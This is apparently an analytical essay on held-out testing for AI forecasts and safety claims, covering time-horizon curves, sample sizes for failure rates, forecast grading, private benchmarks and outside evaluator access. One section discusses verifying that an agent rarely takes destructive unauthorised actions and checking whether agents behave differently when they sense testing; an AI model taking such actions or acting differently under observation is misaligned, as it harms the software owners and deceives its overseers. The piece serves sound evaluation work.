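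Suppose a government agency needs to know how soon AI systems will complete projects that take a person a year. One forecaster expects time horizons to keep doubling every four months. Another expects the first doubling to take four months and each later doubling to take 10% less time than the one before, as in AI 2027's accelerating curve. The agency holds out all systems released from now on.

After 12 months the first curve gives 3 doublings and the second 3.39. The gap grows to 1.17 doublings after 18 months and 2.70 after 24.

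Suppose also that each measured horizon has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the true value, roughly the error bar that METR describes as typical in the past. A factor of two is one doubling, so the standard deviation, σ, is about 0.51 doublings. The agency decides in advance to accept whichever curve is closer to the measurement on a logarithmic scale. If *g* is the gap between the curves in doublings, the agency picks the right one with probability Φ(*g*/2σ), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations.

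| Months | Gap in doublings | Ratio of the two horizons | Chance that one system gives the right answer | Systems with independent errors needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 65% | 19 |
| 18 | 1.17 | 2.3 | 88% | 3 |
| 24 | 2.70 | 6.5 | 99.6% | 1 |

A single system reaches 95% reliability between 20 and 21 months. Before that, the agency needs several systems with independent errors.

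These figures leave out real differences between systems, since a leading system can be above or below the trend on its release date. If that scatter is as large as the measurement error, testing one system at 24 months still gives the right answer 97% of the time, but testing one at 18 months gives it only 79% of the time.

The test also compares only one curve from each family. An exponential with a doubling time of 3.2 months would reach the same horizon at 18 months as the accelerating curve, but the two would be 1.1 doublings apart by 24 months. The agency therefore needs measurements at two or more dates to rule out every exponential.

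### Why errors from a shared task suite don't average out

If METR overestimates how long people need for its longest tasks, every system that completes them gets a horizon that is too long. Testing 19 systems on those tasks repeats the error 19 times. When the errors of *n* systems have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*],

which never falls below ρσ². If ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of systems would give the right answer only 70% of the time at 12 months. At 18 months they would reach 95%, about as good as two systems with independent errors.

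If the agency measures the old and new systems on the same suite, a shared error that is the same at every task length doesn't affect the number of doublings. An error that grows with task length changes that number, and METR acknowledges that such an error could distort its estimate of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Changing the task suite can matter almost as much as the choice of curve. When METR revised its tasks and testing software in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over 18 months, those rates differ by 0.86 doublings, about three-quarters of the gap the agency is trying to detect. Errors would be independent only if the suites were separate, preferably built by separate teams that collected their own human completion times.

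The suite also needs tasks of the right length. If the horizon starts at a 40-hour working week, it would be about 900 hours on the first curve and 2,000 on the second after 18 months. After 24 months it would be about 2,600 and 16,600 hours, or more than one working year against more than eight. Suitable tasks would therefore be hardest to make at the date when testing one system could easily settle the question.

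### The same procedure for a safety claim

Suppose a developer wants to let an agent change the company's software without a person approving each change. The developer claims the agent does something destructive and unauthorised in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks, including kinds of task absent from its safety training. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, the developer will keep human approval. The baseline is the previous agent's rate on the same tasks.

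The held-out set should contain whole kinds of work, such as database repair, and whole kinds of pressure, such as an impossible deadline. Its size depends on how costly a mistake would be. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from *L*, the cost of deploying an unsafe system relative to that of a needless delay, and *O*, the odds beforehand that the system is unsafe. A clean result must multiply those odds by at most

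τ = 1/(*LO*).

If *L* is 100 and the odds are even, τ is 0.01. Kaur's formula then requires 9,204 independent tasks without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000.

Simulating that test shows that a system at the acceptable rate, one failure in 2,000 tasks, has only a 1% chance of completing all 9,204 without a failure. A clean result would be strong evidence, but the test would reject almost every system at that rate. The test can avoid this by allowing some failures. With about 31,400 tasks and a limit of 22 failures, it makes the wrong decision at most 5% of the time for either rate. The developer in the example needs only about 6,300 tasks and a limit of two failures because its rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, are further apart.

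Those numbers hold only if tasks fail independently, but tasks of the same kind often fail together. If the developer thoroughly tests 20 randomly chosen kinds of work and finds no fault, a fault could still exist in up to 14% of all kinds, at 95% confidence. To reduce that figure, the developer would have to test more kinds of work rather than more tasks of the same 20 kinds.

The developer must also say what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found an unusually harmful response to four of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

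A skilled attacker's hundred attempts count as only one trial if each attempt builds on the last. A few such campaigns can still provide strong evidence. If a campaign exposes 90% of unsafe systems and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones, three independent campaigns that find nothing multiply the odds that the system is acceptable by 729. The developer would need to measure the 90% detection rate on agents known to misbehave, and check whether the result changes when the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested.

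The claim should expire when the developer retrains the agent or gives it new tools or permissions. Kaur also recommends registering the harms, sampling plan and decision rule in advance. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI systems, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

### Forecasts made before the results

A dated forecast is a natural held-out test because the forecaster can't fit it to results that don't exist yet. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early example. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted its final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of systems trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It used no partial results from the run. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate but gives no numerical error.

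Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also registered predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI used a power law in compute, as Krajewski and colleagues later did for benchmark scores, but fitted it to the logarithm of the success rate averaged over problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI's chart shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. It reports that predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

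The test did extrapolate in scale, but OpenAI could fit the formula only to problems that every small system had solved at least once in many tries. The test therefore could not show whether a large system would suddenly solve problems that none of the small ones had solved. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as systems grew. A forecaster extending that trend would have predicted a further fall, but GPT-4's accuracy rose.

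AI Digest's survey on progress in 2025 covered more kinds of outcomes. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of the survey's 421 participants with the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
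| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts easily beat a baseline that assumed no change, which is good evidence that participants could predict benchmark scores a year ahead. It is much weaker evidence about their longer-term views, because participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected this later.

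The survey also shows why a test needs fixed inputs and a fixed source for the result. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and some participants probably relied on older reference scores. The RE-Bench result came from one system on five of the seven tasks. The question of whether OpenAI would raise its persuasion risk rating had no answer because OpenAI removed the category.

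Three other ratings did rise, and the median forecasts had given those rises probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%. The average squared error of these forecasts was 0.26, while answering 50% every time would have given 0.25. Three outcomes are too few to judge forecasters on, but these give no sign of skill.

Even an accurate forecast of a score can be misleading about capability. Epoch AI later found errors in 43% of the problems in FrontierMath's main set. If the 40.7% score came from that set and the system got no credit on faulty problems, it solved about 71% of the problems without errors.

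The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in early 2026. It converted each numerical prediction for 2025 into a pace, where 100% means exactly on schedule, and put overall progress at about 65%, weighting each category of prediction equally. The average over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Weighting by category was sensible because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, but a rule fixed in advance would have stopped the choice from affecting the grade.

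A second grading later in 2026 put the pace at 70% to 90%. By then the project had dropped some of the 2025 predictions, so the two grades cover different sets and the rise doesn't by itself show that progress sped up. Grading by pace also assumes that the scenario has the right shape and can only be wrong about timing. The most dramatic predictions in AI 2027 depend on later acceleration, but in the worked example an accelerating curve was only 0.39 doublings ahead of an exponential after a year. Being roughly on schedule in the first year is therefore weak evidence for the acceleration.

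### Who holds a private test

Someone has to hold a private test, pay for it and decide who sees it. FrontierMath shows how these roles can conflict. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems in the original main set. It can see the problems and all the solutions except those to 50 held-out problems. Epoch AI may test any company's systems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers.

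OpenAI also agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally, according to an Epoch AI statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The 50-problem holdout gives outsiders only a weak check for an unfair advantage. For a system that scores about 40%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 15 points between the 50 held-out problems and the other 250. OpenAI also receives the statements of the held-out problems, so its staff or systems could work on them without the official solutions. Nothing in these sources suggests that OpenAI misused its access, but the arrangement requires more trust than one in which the developer sees none of the material.

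Running the test can also leak the questions, because a tester normally sends them to the developer's servers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI ran one DeepSeek system through a different company for data security. That was possible because anyone can download the system's weights. For a closed system, the tester has to rely on an agreement about what the developer may record. According to the same page, OpenAI's own published FrontierMath results are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because they used a different setup and, in some cases, a different set of problems.

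Keeping test questions private also makes errors harder to find, because fewer people can check the answers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, together 42% of the full set of 350. Public tests can also have serious errors, as SWE-bench Verified did, but outsiders can look for them. A holder of private questions should therefore pay for independent checks before using the test for an important decision.

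A test made of unsolved problems doesn't need a secret answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open mathematical problems and required proofs or disproofs that the computer program Lean could check. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

A test built from unsolved problems can become outdated quickly. Epoch AI announced its test of 68 such problems on 1 September 2026, and in October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, including solutions to many of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*. Later systems may train on those proofs. The low score on the test also applied only to particular systems with a fixed budget, so it did not show that the problems would stay unsolved for long.

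For a related set of open problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* offers all developers the same non-exclusive paid access to the programs that check solutions. This removes one developer's advantage, but anyone with a checker can make many attempts, so the test still needs a limit on attempts or spending.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Safety claims often depend on evidence that only the developer has. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 made such an argument, concluding that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic system, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. An outside review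 is more useful when the reviewer can publish such a finding.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier assessments. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. A test at public release comes too late for risks that arise while a company is using the system internally.

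METR's later assessment of Anthropic used such an arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR had the right to say so, to disclose whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and to list the important topics it could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where they have to trust METR's judgement, but they can't check it.

That assessment also shows why the failing result needs a rule for uncertainty. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one year. By then, Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft of its AI and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026, it said it did not believe its systems had reached that point.

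METR's range for the speed-up by October, 1.3 to 3, includes values on both sides of the threshold of two, so the result of the test depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic fails if it must show that the speed-up is below the threshold, but the same estimate is not enough for critics to show that the threshold has been crossed. For a threshold that triggers safety measures, putting the burden on Anthropic seems better, because waiting for certainty could delay the measures until after they are needed.

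### Cost and the problem of a new regime

A good held-out test can take a lot of human work. To measure the 18-month horizons in the worked example, the agency might want 20 tasks of about 900 hours each, with three people timed on each task. That would take 54,000 hours, or about 27 working years. High reliability also takes more work to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

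The agency could save money by using estimated human times, but the estimates may share an error that prevents the test from distinguishing the curves. It could also test a shorter-range prediction that differs between the rivals. For example, if acceleration comes from AI's growing contribution to research, that contribution should keep rising from one generation of systems to the next. Developers could measure this every few months without needing tasks that take a person a year.

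All held-out data come from the past, so no held-out test can cover a regime that hasn't begun, such as one in which AI systems do nearly all AI research. This limitation matters most for the forecasts with the largest consequences. For example, there is little data on how quickly doubling times shrink, but according to METR, changing the assumption about this in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

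A forecaster can test a method on past changes of regime. For example, they could fit curves only to systems released before reasoning systems appeared in September 2024, then score the forecasts for later systems. If the forecasts failed, the method would need wider intervals or a different set of curves. Success on this one change would be weak evidence that the method could handle another.

The agency may not be able to wait for a decisive result. If its preparations take three years, a test that takes 20 months could use up more than half the time available. It would do better to begin the preparations that both curves justify and decide in advance which results would lead it to expand them.
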